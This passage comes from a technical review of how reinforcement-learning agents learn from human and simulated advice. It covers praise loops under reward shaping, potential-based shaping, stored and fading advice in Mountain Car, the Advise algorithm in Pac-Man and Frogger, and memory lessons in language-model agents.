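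How large does the extra reward have to be? Papudesi and Huber (2003), in *Learning from Reinforcement and Advice Using Composite Reward Functions*, worked this out for a robot that finds its way between marked locations. Consider two neighbouring states, and let the one nearer the goal be worth γⁿR, where R is the reward at the goal. An adviser adds a reward r each time the robot moves from the farther state to the nearer one. Going back and making the move again is unprofitable only if

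$$r < (1-\gamma^2)\,\gamma^{\,n-1} R$$

On the bottom step of the staircase, n is 0 and the limit is 0.21. With fifteen moves still to go, the limit is below 0.05. Praise that looks small next to the final reward can therefore trap an agent early in a long task, even when it is correctly given for a move towards the goal.

Too much punishment can have the same result. If the adviser punishes every action that leads out of a cycle heavily enough, staying in the cycle becomes the least bad option. Papudesi and Huber therefore limit the advice reward from above and below. In their demonstration, the adviser first recommended one move, and the robot changed its route to include it. The adviser then also recommended a move back, which could have created a loop, but the robot still reached its target. However, their general limit depends on each action's value, which the learner does not know at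 first. If the learner's value estimates start at zero, the limit allows no praise at the start of training, when praise would help most.

### People praise in loops

Human advisers readily give feedback that makes these loops possible. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk to a house along a path without entering the garden. Each person judged 24 single moves on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats, which the researchers coded from −1 to +1. The researchers then added up each person's feedback for a six-step circle that followed the path most of the way and came back through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A dog that acted only to collect treats would have kept circling and never entered the house.

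About half of these people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another large group rewarded any move that kept the dog on the path, even when it walked away from the house, so a dog could have collected treats by pacing up and down. Only one person gave feedback suited to a learner that maximises reward.

The problem was smaller when people trained one dog over several days, because they praised it less as it improved. In that experiment, the average for the circle was +0.67, and 24 of 37 people gave a positive total.

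The dogs in both experiments followed a script. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) had people train real learning algorithms instead. Some of the algorithms treated feedback as reward to maximise, and others treated it as a comment on whether an action was correct. People could teach the second kind the whole task. They taught the reward-maximisers to stay on the path but usually couldn't teach them to go into the house, because these learners kept returning along the path to earn more praise. People didn't reduce their praise for the moves the learners were exploiting.

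The algorithms could have learned the task from suitable rewards. All of them succeeded when the researchers replaced the people with simulated teachers who gave a large reward for reaching the house and none for the steps on the way. Reward-maximisers that planned ahead using a model of the garden were better at finding the loop, so they did worse with human teachers than simpler ones that learned by trial and error.

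These results suggest that advice accuracy is an incomplete measure. Most of the people who rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones would score well on it, but their feedback would still have misled a learner that treated it as reward. *Policy shaping* avoids this problem because it uses labels as evidence about which action is right, so a thousand "right" labels on the same action only make the learner more certain of it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) also concludes from the earlier research that feedback is better understood as a comment on the agent's behaviour than as reward.

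### A reward that cannot create loops

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add reward without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. Moving from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's row of states, the potentials rise by 3 from each state to the next. The agent still earns an extra 3 for moving right, but it now loses 3 for moving left, and each round trip loses it 2 overall.

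To see why this works in general, add up the extra reward over a whole episode that starts in state s₀, discounting each step as usual:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The total extra reward is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't make one way of behaving better than another. Klassen shows that the extra reward lowers the optimal Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions doesn't change.

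A wrong potential does not change which policy is best. If an adviser scores the top of the staircase highest, the learner may waste many episodes near the top, but leaving by the door is still the best policy. The potential may also change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep revising the potential with guidance from a model that interprets images and text.

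The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, because otherwise the last term doesn't cancel. Suppose the designer gives the exit at the top of the staircase a potential of 2 and every other state a potential of zero. The agent would then get an extra 1.8 for going up from the top step, which is more than the reward for reaching the door, so it would leave by the wrong exit.

The guarantee covers which policy is best but not how quickly the agent finds it, so a bad potential can still slow the agent down a great deal. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of a potential depends on the agent's initial Q-values and the task's own reward, and that adding a constant to the potential can make it more effective.

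Human feedback rarely fits the condition. Ignoring discounting, a person who gives +1 for a step forward would have to give exactly −1 for the step back, and any two routes between the same two states would have to earn the same total. The people training virtual dogs broke the condition by praising progress more than they punished retreat. Praising a move at one time and ignoring it later also breaks it. Potentials are allowed to change over time, but an agent leaving a state must still give up exactly the potential that the state had when the agent arrived, and people giving praise don't keep track of that. Purely random reversals are the exception, because if the correct labels met the condition, the noisy labels would also meet it on average.

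There is some direct evidence that inconsistent feedback does harm. A 2021 survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describes a 2011 algorithm that treated a trainer's feedback as a reward of +0.5 or −0.5, and no feedback as zero. The algorithm learned useful policies from consistent feedback and worse ones when the feedback became inconsistent.

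Reward functions written by language models can have the same problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the rewards its models generated do not have the potential-based form and carry no guarantee. A bonus that the agent can collect at every step may favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. Giving each bonus only once prevents the agent from accumulating it, but can still change which course of action the agent prefers.

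### What makes a task fragile

Wrong advice does the most damage when it leads to a failure the learner can't reverse. With L = 0.25, C = 0.8 and full obedience, a learner in the cleaning task makes about one wrong move in 20. A mistake it can undo with one more move lowers its reward by 0.02, while a fatal one lowers it by about 1.9, nearly a hundred times as much. As this difference would suggest, learners could tolerate advice that was much less accurate in the 2016 version of the task, which blocked fatal actions, than in the 2018 version.

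*Long episodes* give the learner more chances to make a fatal mistake. With f = 0.5 and L = 0.25, a learner that follows 95 per cent accurate advice for 100 moves has the same 53 per cent chance of survival as one that follows 75 per cent accurate advice for 20. To survive nine episodes in ten, it needs an adviser who is right about 96 per cent of the time over 20 moves, 99.2 per cent over 100 and 99.9 per cent over 1,000. The learner's own mistakes also accumulate, so length alone is no reason to ignore advice. The break-even accuracy, 1 − e/f, is the same for episodes of any length, but a longer episode increases both the benefit of a good adviser and the harm done by a bad one.

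A fully obedient agent can't use what it has learned to reject bad advice, so it can keep failing for as long as the advice continues. The cleaning task has only about 65 fatal combinations of state and action, and each is fatal every time. An agent that refused to repeat any move that had already ended an episode could therefore fail at most about 65 times, however bad the adviser was.

Errors that repeat in the same states are worse than scattered ones mainly when the adviser gives advice often. Suppose a route passes through 20 different states, 5 per cent of the advice is wrong, and following wrong advice is always fatal. If the adviser gives advice on a quarter of the moves, a learner that always follows it survives 78 per cent of episodes when the errors are scattered and 75 per cent when they all fall in one state. If the adviser gives advice on every move, survival falls to 36 per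 cent with scattered errors and to zero with concentrated ones.

Q-learning can't help in that last case because it needs to keep trying every action in every state. The learner never gets to try the right action in the state where the adviser is always wrong. Bignold and colleagues point out that an agent can cause the same problem by storing a wrong recommendation and always following it, even if the adviser made the mistake only once.

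## What happens when the agent remembers wrong advice?

An agent that stores wrong advice repeats the mistake every time it returns to the same state, whereas an agent that uses each recommendation once and then forgets it makes the mistake on only one move. If the agent stores the advice as a rule, it also makes the mistake in states the adviser never saw. Even a random slip becomes a systematic error if the agent keeps the first recommendation and never asks again. Storing advice is still useful because people don't have to repeat it. In a 2021 study, Bignold and colleagues found that an agent can learn much faster by storing advice that is about 95 per cent accurate, but only if it gradually stops following that advice.

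### The Mountain Car experiment

Bignold and colleagues ran most of their tests on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car starts at rest near the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. The engine is too weak for a direct climb, so the car must roll back and forth to build up momentum. At each step, the agent can push left, push right or do nothing. Every step gives a reward of −1, and an episode ends when the car reaches the top or after 1,000 steps.

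The researchers divided position and velocity into 20 ranges each, which makes 400 states. The agents used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.25, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and each set-up had 100 runs. For the advisers, the best action was to push the car in the direction it was already moving.

Three simulated advisers gave action advice and three gave evaluative feedback. In each set, the "realistic" adviser matched the accuracy and frequency of people in an earlier trial, the "optimistic" one was always right and always available, and the "pessimistic" one had half the realistic adviser's accuracy and frequency. An agent that stored action advice never received advice twice for the same state. With the realistic adviser, it received an average of 255 recommendations per run, while an agent that forgot its advice received 134,590. At 94.87 per cent accuracy, about 13 of the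 255 stored recommendations would have been wrong.

### An agent that always obeyed its memory

Even those few errors caused an agent that always followed stored advice to fail. It did much better than an unassisted learner in the first few episodes, when it had stored little advice and the car's momentum carried it past the occasional wrong push. But as the agent stored more advice, it also stored more wrong advice, until the car could no longer build up the momentum it needed and the agent got stuck.

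The agent that remembered wrong advice could not recover from it, because it never tried another action in the states where it had received that advice, and the adviser never corrected the mistake. With the same adviser at the same accuracy, an agent that forgot each recommendation after using it learned faster than the unassisted learner, even though the adviser kept making mistakes throughout training.

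### Probabilistic policy reuse

Bignold and colleagues solved the problem with *probabilistic policy reuse*, a method in which the agent follows stored guidance only some of the time. At each step, their agent works as follows:

1. If the adviser recommends an action now, the agent takes it and stores it for this state.
2. If the adviser is silent but the agent has stored advice for this state, it follows that advice with probability 0.8.
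3. Otherwise, it chooses for itself with its usual epsilon-greedy rule.
4. After each episode, the probability in step 2 falls by 5 per cent.

Bignold and colleagues do not specify whether the last step subtracts five percentage points from the probability of using stored advice or multiplies it by 0.95. If it subtracts, the agent stops using stored advice after 16 episodes. If it multiplies, the probability is still 48 per cent after 10 episodes, 29 per cent after 20 and 10 per cent after 40.

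With this rule, the agent kept its early advantage and did not get stuck. It continued to outperform both the unassisted learner and the agent that always followed the advice.

Good and bad advice fade at the same rate, so the agent uses its own Q-values to tell them apart. While it follows a recommendation, it learns what the recommended action is worth. By the time the advice has faded, it can use that estimate to decide whether to keep taking the action. If the agent instead follows advice at a fixed rate, it never relies entirely on its own Q-values.

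The starting values probably helped too. All Q-values began at zero and every step gave a reward of −1, so trying an action once lowered its value to −0.25 while untried actions stayed at zero. So the first time the agent chose for itself in a state where it had only followed advice, it would usually try something different. It chose for itself one time in five from the first episode, so it could discover a mistake long before the advice faded.

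When the adviser is perfect, the agent wastes moves by ignoring correct advice and experimenting on its own. Bignold and colleagues accept this drawback on the grounds that people are rarely right all the time.

*Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Fernández and Veloso, 2006) introduced the method to carry over a policy from an old task to a new one. It requires an algorithm such as Q-learning, which can learn one policy while the agent follows another. In the paper's version, the agent follows the old policy with probability 1 at the start of every episode and multiplies that probability by 0.95 after each step. The old policy therefore controls most of the first dozen moves of every episode, however much the agent has learned.

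In one test, a robot that reused old policies had to find a goal in a simulated office. An old policy for a goal in the same room sped up learning considerably, but policies for very different goals made the robot do worse than if it had learned from scratch. The agents in the 2021 study were better protected against bad guidance because their probability of following it never went back up.

### How accurate does stored advice have to be?

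Bignold and colleagues then compared agents that used advice once with agents that stored it and followed it less and less often.

| Advice | Accuracy | Frequency | Used once | Stored and fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action, optimistic | 100% | 100% | Fast | Equally fast |
| Action, realistic | 94.87% | 47.32% | Faster than no advice | Learned almost immediately |
| Action, pessimistic | 47.44% | 23.66% | Better than stored advice | Worse than unstored advice |
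| Evaluative, optimistic | 100% | 100% | Fast | Slightly slower |
| Evaluative, realistic | 48.47% | 26.86% | Reached the top but never found the best solution | Faster than no advice |
| Evaluative, pessimistic | 24.24% | 13.43% | Failed | Failed |

Storing advice helped with the realistic action adviser and hurt with the pessimistic one. This makes sense given how often the agents followed right and wrong advice. In a state where the realistic adviser has already given advice, an agent without storage follows right advice on 45 per cent of its visits and wrong advice on 2.4 per cent. An agent with storage starts out following right advice on 76 per cent of its visits and wrong advice on 4 per cent. With the pessimistic adviser, storage raises the share of visits on which the agent follows right advice from 11 to 38 per cent, but it also raises the share for wrong advice from 12 to 42 per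 cent.

The agent that stored the pessimistic adviser's recommendations collected only 63 per run, about 33 of which would have been wrong. The adviser would eventually have commented on any state the car kept visiting, so the low count suggests that the car spent most of its time in a small part of the valley. Storing advice must start to help at some accuracy between 47 and 95 per cent, but the experiment can't narrow that range. The comparison is also imperfect because the pessimistic adviser spoke half as often as the realistic one.

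With realistic evaluative feedback, the agent that stored its labels learned faster than one with no adviser, even though more than half the labels were wrong. Bignold and colleagues credit the fading, which let the agent eventually disregard wrong labels. Fading also removes the praise loops that extra reward can create, because the extra reward disappears. It explains why stored feedback did better than unstored feedback, which never stopped: the agent that stored labels received only 117 per run, while the other received 486,503. But being able to ignore bad feedback does not explain why it was better than having none.

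One possible explanation is that the labels were more informative than their stated accuracy suggests. Bignold and colleagues create errors by replacing the best action with another one. If their program made the replacement first and then compared the agent's move with the replacement, it would label the best action "right" 48 per cent of the time and each of the other two 26 per cent of the time. These labels would favour the best action, even though most of its labels would be wrong. The paper does not describe the procedure in enough detail to confirm this.

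With fading, the agent with the pessimistic evaluative adviser still never solved the task during the experiment. Bad feedback can therefore do lasting damage even if the agent gradually stops using it.

### Advisers who know only part of the task

Another experiment on Mountain Car used four advisers that covered different parts of the valley. One gave advice everywhere, one only on the left slope, one only on the lower half of that slope, and one only in a narrow strip at the bottom. Agents that stored the last adviser's advice ended up performing worse than an unassisted learner.

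Bignold and colleagues suspect that the advice faded too slowly, so the agent was still following it when it should have relied on its own experience. This would only partly explain the poor performance, because the adviser's recommendations for the bottom of the valley were correct before the program added errors. The paper does not give the error rate for this experiment. If it was the realistic rate, about two of the 45 stored recommendations would have been wrong, in a place the car has to cross on every swing. But an agent that received the same knowledge as three rules instead of 45 separate recommendations did equally badly, so errors in a couple of states probably don't fully explain the result.

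### Storing advice as rules

Rules save the adviser even more work. The adviser gives a condition and an action, such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right", and the agent applies the rule in every state where the condition holds.

Bignold and colleagues organised the advice with *ripple-down rules*, a method for building a decision tree one correction at a time. The agent stores each rule with the situation that prompted it. When the adviser disagrees with what the agent is about to do, the program shows the current situation next to the stored one. The adviser names a relevant difference and recommends a different action, and the program attaches this to the old rule as an exception. The adviser does not need to know the rest of the tree.

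In Mountain Car, an adviser who knew the whole valley needed two rules, compared with 254 separate recommendations. In a second task, a simulated car earned a reward equal to its speed at every step and lost 100 for each collision. The adviser again needed two rules, compared with 232 recommendations. Rules and recommendations led to about the same performance in both tasks.

The driving rules told the car to turn away from obstacles, but sometimes it's better to stay close to one and keep up speed. Agents that used these rules still outperformed the unassisted learner. A rule that is wrong in some states can therefore be worth storing if it is useful in most states and the agent eventually learns where to ignore it.

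A completely wrong rule would do far more harm than a wrong recommendation for one state. If one of the two Mountain Car rules were reversed, the agent would push the wrong way in about half of the 400 states. But the adviser could fix the rule with one correction, while 13 scattered errors would need 13 corrections. Bignold and colleagues did not test either case.

### States that never repeat

Storing advice state by state stops working when the agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) counted how often agents reused such advice. Agents reused it an average of 18 times in a task where a cart balances a pole, and an average of zero times in a task with a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 105 numbers.

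*Broad-persistent advising* groups similar states and stores one action for the whole group. *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Bignold and colleagues, 2022) presents it, alongside rules, as a way to make advice cover more than one state. However, correct advice can become wrong when the agent applies it to a neighbouring state, and the adviser's accuracy does not reflect these errors.

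Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2023), in *Towards a Broad-Persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, used *k*-means clustering, which sorts states into a chosen number of groups by closeness. They used only three groups for the pole-balancing task and four for a robot that had to cross a room. With the realistic adviser, storing advice raised the average reward from 178.9 to 183.65 in the first task and from 451 to 616 in the second.

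It is surprising that such coarse groups worked, because the push needed to balance a pole changes constantly. They probably worked because the probability of reusing advice fell by 5 per cent at every step instead of every episode. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach* (2021), Nguyen and colleagues explain that their agent remembered advice for only a few steps, and warn that keeping it longer with so few groups would produce many wrong suggestions.

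Agents with the pessimistic adviser did worse than agents with no advice, whether or not they stored the advice. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to an accuracy of 23.658 per cent, but their own table lists that figure as the frequency and gives the accuracy as 47.435 per cent. The pole task has only two actions, so advice with that accuracy is slightly worse than choosing at random.

Liang and Cruz replaced the groups with a neural network that compares the last 16 states with earlier situations in which the agent received advice. The agent finds the five most similar situations and, if their stored actions agree well enough, takes a vote or an average of those actions. This improved early learning in all four tasks. However, in a variant of the pole task where the agent chooses how hard to push, reward dropped again later in training. Liang and Cruz attribute the drop to stored advice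 that no longer suited the situation. With the four-legged robot, a looser standard of similarity improved early results but then prevented the agent from settling on a good policy.

These problems arose with an adviser who was always right. When Liang and Cruz lowered the adviser's accuracy to 90 per cent for the four-legged robot, their agent was sensitive to the errors, as were the agents they compared it with. The network can find advice from a similar situation, but it has no way to check whether that advice was good.

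### "On a ladder, go up"

A stored rule can do harm even when it is right in every state it covers. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo has to climb several ladders to reach her baby. The agent uses *relational* reinforcement learning, which describes a state by objects and the relations between them, such as "on a ladder" or "left of a ladder", instead of by pixels. One rule about ladders therefore applies to many different screens.

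With no enemies in the game, the agent learned a nearly optimal policy by itself. The researchers then added the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" by raising the Q-value of going up. The agent got stuck in a loop of climbing down ladders so that it could climb up them again, rather than learning faster.

The advice was good, but storing it as a value caused the problem. Raising the Q-value makes being on a ladder look more rewarding than it is. The learning rule then passes part of this false value to any move that leads to a ladder, including the move back down. The agents in the 2021 study stored action advice separately from their Q-values and used it only to choose moves, so the advice could not create a loop in this way.

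Golivand and colleagues measured the damage by counting how many rules the trained agent followed from a reference list written by the language model GPT-5.

| Advice in Kangaroo | No enemies | With a monkey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% |
| Extra reward only | 100% | 25% |
| Rule given in advance | 100% | 25% |
| Rule and extra reward | 67% | 25% |
| Advice on request, action only | not tested | 75% |
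| Advice on request, with conditions | not tested | 100% |

This evidence is weaker than the description of the loop makes it seem. The list for the game without enemies had only three rules, so 67 per cent means the agent broke one of them. It did so only when the researchers combined the stored rule with extra reward. With the stored rule alone, the score stayed at 100 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with their description, in which the stored rule caused serious trouble without much extra reward. The example shows convincingly how a stored rule can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

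Advice worked much better when the agent asked for it. After each round of training, the agent picked the state where it was least certain what to do and asked an expert. It could ask up to three times in Kangaroo and up to five times in the submarine game Seaquest. It stored the answers and used them with probabilistic policy reuse.

The agent also did better when the expert explained which features of the state mattered. In Seaquest, for example, the expert advised the submarine to surface because its oxygen was low, regardless of where the divers were. After 300,000 training steps, the agent's average return was 110 with such explanations and 40 without them. The oxygen rule is useful because the agent applies it in many states, as it does the ladder rule.

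### Rules that agents write for themselves

Many agents based on language models now store written lessons from earlier tasks and read them before starting a new one. An agent can store bad advice this way and follow it repeatedly, although this is not reinforcement learning because the model does not change. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* that one collection of lessons lowered an agent's success rate by 69.6 points compared with having no lessons.

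One of the harmful lessons was to always include an answer when reporting a task as complete, even though many tasks required none. With lessons like this one, the agent gave an unwanted answer in 69 per cent of the tasks that required no answer, compared with 37.5 per cent without such lessons. The model that reviewed the lessons still marked this one as helpful 123 times and never as harmful, because it saw only attempts made with the lesson and could not compare them with attempts made without it.

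Pham and colleagues included or left out groups of lessons at random on practice tasks and kept those that raised the success rate. Across their experiments, agents succeeded 66.9 per cent of the time with the selected lessons, 55.5 per cent with all of them and 54.1 per cent with none. When the agent chose which lessons to keep, it succeeded 53.8 per cent of the time.

Correct lessons can also become wrong over time. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents relied on experience with tools that had since changed, and lost much of the benefit that up-to-date experience would have given them. This happened with every type of memory tested.

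*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) points out that after a bad rule is deleted, an agent may derive it again from its records of the actions it took while following the rule. The evidence is a correlation between earlier and later rules. The paper also compares agents that stored only records of past attempts with agents that stored only the rules they had drawn from such records, using three models on three sets of tasks. The agents with records did better in seven of the nine comparisons, by as much as 12 points, and were at most about one point behind in the other two.

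## Why do some experiments find that inaccurate advice still helps?

In several experiments, agents learned faster from an adviser who was often wrong than they did alone. Most of these agents either weighed the advice against their own experience or worked on a task where they could undo a wrong move. The robot in the 2018 table-cleaning study was an exception, because it obeyed its adviser outright and a wrong move could end its episode.

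### Labels as evidence

The best-known counterexample is the 2013 study by Griffith and colleagues. Their Advise algorithm treats each "right" or "wrong" label as evidence about one action. The action starts at even odds, and each net "right" label multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), where C is the adviser's accuracy. With C = 0.8 the multiplier is 4, so three net labels give a probability of 0.985. With C = 0.55 the multiplier is only 1.22, and ten net labels give a probability of about 0.88. If the action is right, it takes about five labels to reach a net three with C = 0.8, and about 100 to reach a net ten with C = 0.55.

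If only one action can be right, labels on the other actions count as well. With Δ for an action's "right" labels minus its "wrong" ones, the probability of action a is proportional to

$$C^{\Delta_a}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a} \Delta_j}$$

In a game with four moves and C = 0.8, one "wrong" label on each of three moves raises the probability of the fourth from 25 to 57 per cent.

The agent multiplies these probabilities by the ones it has worked out from its own rewards. A wrong label shifts the odds by a factor of four in the wrong direction, but later labels or a few bad results can shift them back. The label also arrives after the agent has moved, so it can't immediately cause a fatal move. This matters because meeting the ghost in Pac-Man, or a car or water in Frogger, ended the game and subtracted 500 points, as many as winning added.

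### Results in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with reward shaping and two other older methods. *Action biasing* leaves the task's reward unchanged but adds a bonus or penalty to an action's estimated value when the agent chooses. *Control sharing* uses the feedback to choose the action with a certain probability. With this study's settings, a single label raised that probability to 1, and it then fell by only a thousandth per step, so control sharing came close to always following the feedback.

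In the table below, 0 means the agent did no better than an unassisted learner over 300 episodes, and 1 is the highest possible reward. Each cell gives the Pac-Man score, then the Frogger score.

| Method | Every move labelled, all labels right | Half of moves labelled, 80% right | Headed "reduced consistency" | Headed "reduced frequency" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.13 / 0.22 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 |
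| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.05 | −0.47 / 0 | 0.14 / 0.03 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −0.18 / 0.01 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 |

In the last two columns, either the headings or the settings are swapped. The paper lists L = 0.1 and C = 1 under "reduced consistency", which describes rare but perfect feedback, and L = 1 and C = 0.55 under "reduced frequency", which describes constant but poor feedback. This matters because five of the six negative scores are in the "reduced consistency" column. If the printed settings are correct, the damage in that column came from rare feedback rather than incorrect feedback.

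The headings are probably correct. The paper's discussion treats the worst score, −2.87, as a case of inaccurate feedback. Labelling one move in ten perfectly also provides more than ten times as much information as labelling every move with 55 per cent accuracy, so it would be strange if Advise gained nothing from the perfect labels and a fair amount from the poor ones. If the headings are correct, feedback that was wrong 45 per cent of the time neither helped nor hurt Advise, while all three older methods did worse than the unassisted learner in Pac-Man.

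The scores for 80 per cent accuracy don't have this problem and are the best evidence in the study. Agents using Advise learned faster in both games, even though the feedback was wrong one time in five. Control sharing, which had the same kind of feedback but followed it almost blindly, gained nothing in Frogger and scored −0.18 in Pac-Man, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Obedient learners in the table-cleaning task also gained nothing from advice that was right 80 per cent of the time.

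Errors may still have hurt Advise's performance badly. Its score in Pac-Man fell from 0.77 with perfect feedback to 0.13 in the 80 per cent case. But the adviser also labelled only half as many moves in that case, so we can't tell from the table how much of the drop came from the errors.

Advise kept its advantage in a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, again with 80 per cent accurate labels on half of the moves. The other methods now made almost no difference, because their influence faded at a rate that suited the small game but was too fast for agents in the large one to benefit.

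### Misjudging the adviser

In these tests Griffith and colleagues gave Advise the adviser's true accuracy, which in practice would have to be estimated. They therefore also tested wrong estimates when the true accuracy was 0.8. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent discounted the labels so heavily that it learned about as slowly as it would have alone. With an estimate of 1.0, it learned faster. An agent that treats the labels as always correct follows the majority when they conflict, and the majority is usually right when labels are frequent and mostly correct. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating the adviser's accuracy can still leave the agent with a poor policy if feedback is very rare.

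Action biasing was more vulnerable to misplaced trust in the adviser. The user has to choose how many points each label is worth. In Pac-Man, a value of 1,000 gave better results than no advice when 80 per cent of the labels were accurate. At 55 per cent accuracy, the same value made the agent perform far worse than it did without advice, and the best value tested was zero, which means ignoring the adviser.

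Overconfidence in an adviser becomes harmful when the adviser is wrong more often than right. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, tested Advise with simulated trainers of varying accuracy in a similar Pac-Man game, with labels on a fifth of the moves. When they fixed the assumed accuracy at 0.8 regardless of the trainer's true accuracy, performance suffered severely. They then let the agent estimate each trainer's accuracy by comparing the labels with its own Q-values, and a trainer who was right 20 per cent of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80 per cent.

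The formula reverses the bad labels without any special rule. With C = 0.2, the multiplier C/(1 − C) is a quarter, so a "right" label makes an action less likely. Reversal works so well only because there are two labels. If an adviser who recommends one of seven actions is always wrong, each recommendation rules out one action and leaves six possible.

With eight trainers whose accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimates all converged on the true values, and the agent learned faster than it did alone or with an assumed accuracy of 0.8. But the method estimates only one average accuracy for each trainer, so it would not identify the states where a mostly reliable trainer is always wrong. Yamagata and colleagues suggest separate estimates for groups of states as a next step.

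The same idea works when advisers compare two examples of behaviour and pick the better one. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a simulated robot that learned to open a door from four experts, one of whom always picked the worse example. The paper's method learned a negative weight for this expert and kept a high success rate, while PEBBLE, an earlier method for learning from such comparisons, deteriorated sharply. When this expert's answers were uninformative instead, the weight stayed near zero.

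An agent can learn from labels that contain many errors, even without estimating how much to trust them, if it receives enough labels. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), a teacher judged every step with a fixed probability of error. The agents learned both test tasks completely from these labels alone at every tested error rate below 50 per cent.

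### Do the errors average out with real people?

Repeated labels correct a simulated adviser's random mistakes, but a person who misjudges a situation once will probably misjudge it again. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues acknowledge this problem in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, but Advise still worked when they tested it with 26 people.

Each person watched the same recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a good move and another for a bad one. The researchers assumed an accuracy of 0.7 for everyone. They trained agents for 1,000 games with each person's labels and averaged the scores. On one board, agents scored 426 without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with human teachers. On the other, the scores were 354, 372 and 413. Human teachers raised the score twice as much as the simulated teacher on the first board and about three times as much on the second.

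The simulated teacher did worse because its labels were based on only one way of winning. It labelled every other move "wrong", including moves that would also have won, while people approved of several good strategies. Some of this useful human feedback was therefore inaccurate by the simulated teacher's standard. The study did not measure how often people were actually wrong, so it doesn't show what error rate Advise can tolerate.

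Language models may also repeat their errors when an agent queries them again. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026) tests for this by having the agent repeat or rephrase its query after a wrong answer. If the model keeps returning the same wrong answer, more queries only increase the agent's confidence in the mistake.

### Newtonian Action Advice and Minecraft

The second well-known counterexample uses recommendations instead of labels. It builds on an algorithm from *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2018), which was designed to make agents respond to spoken instructions in a way that people find natural. The algorithm is named after Newton's first law because, after someone says "right", the agent keeps going right until a setting called friction stops it. The agent also stores the instruction for each state it passes through and follows it again on later visits,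 unless the person has since given a different one.

In a simulated rescue from a radiation leak, two instructions ("down" and then "right") let the agent finish in ten steps in every episode, including the first. With instructions available on 20 per cent of steps, the agent learned faster than an Advise agent that received feedback 98 per cent of the time. The adviser was always right in these tests. When there are no errors to filter out, an agent that weighs evidence is bound to be slower than one that obeys.

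Krening and Feigh found that correct advice could turn into bad advice. When the agent followed each instruction for five steps, it did better at first but later earned less reward than an agent that followed each one for a single step. It was still following old instructions when it reached states next to walls, so it kept walking into the walls. Krening and Feigh argue that a person would soon notice and correct this, whereas their simulated adviser gave advice at random times.

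Frazier and Riedl (2019) tested how such agents cope with incorrect advice in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice*. The agent saw only the game's images and had to cross a walled area to reach a character on the far side. It could walk forward, turn left or right, or turn around. Many places looked almost identical, which made it hard to learn the best action from images. The adviser gave advice on 5 or 1 per cent of steps, and was either always accurate or accurate half the time.

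Frazier and Riedl tested an agent that used each recommendation once and a version of Newtonian Action Advice that repeated it for two steps. Both learned much faster than an unassisted agent, even though the researchers gave that agent 1,500 actions per episode instead of 1,000 because it was struggling. Advice helped more when it was accurate and when it was frequent. Frazier and Riedl conclude that "even significantly inaccurate advice is better than no advice".

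The inaccurate adviser was right more often than its label suggests. It recommended a random action half the time and the best action the other half. If only one of the four actions is best, a quarter of the random recommendations would also be right, so the advice would be right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for an agent moving at random.

Mistakes also did little harm, because nothing in the task could kill the agent. It lost half a point for each action and gained 15,000 for reaching the character. Agents that received frequent advice followed it about 75 times per episode. If 38 per cent of that advice was wrong and each mistake took one more action to undo, the mistakes would have lost the agent about 28 points per episode.

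Finally, the agents consulted the adviser only when they were unsure. They measured their uncertainty by the prediction error of their own neural network, so they relied less on both good and bad advice as they learned. They could not detect a bad adviser, because Frazier and Riedl had removed the part of the original algorithm that did this.

The evidence for the conclusion is fairly thin. Each technique had at least five training sessions. The curves that include the unassisted agent show results averaged across all four advisers, so they show that advice helped overall, but not how much it still helped when half of the advice was random.

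### Experiments since 2025

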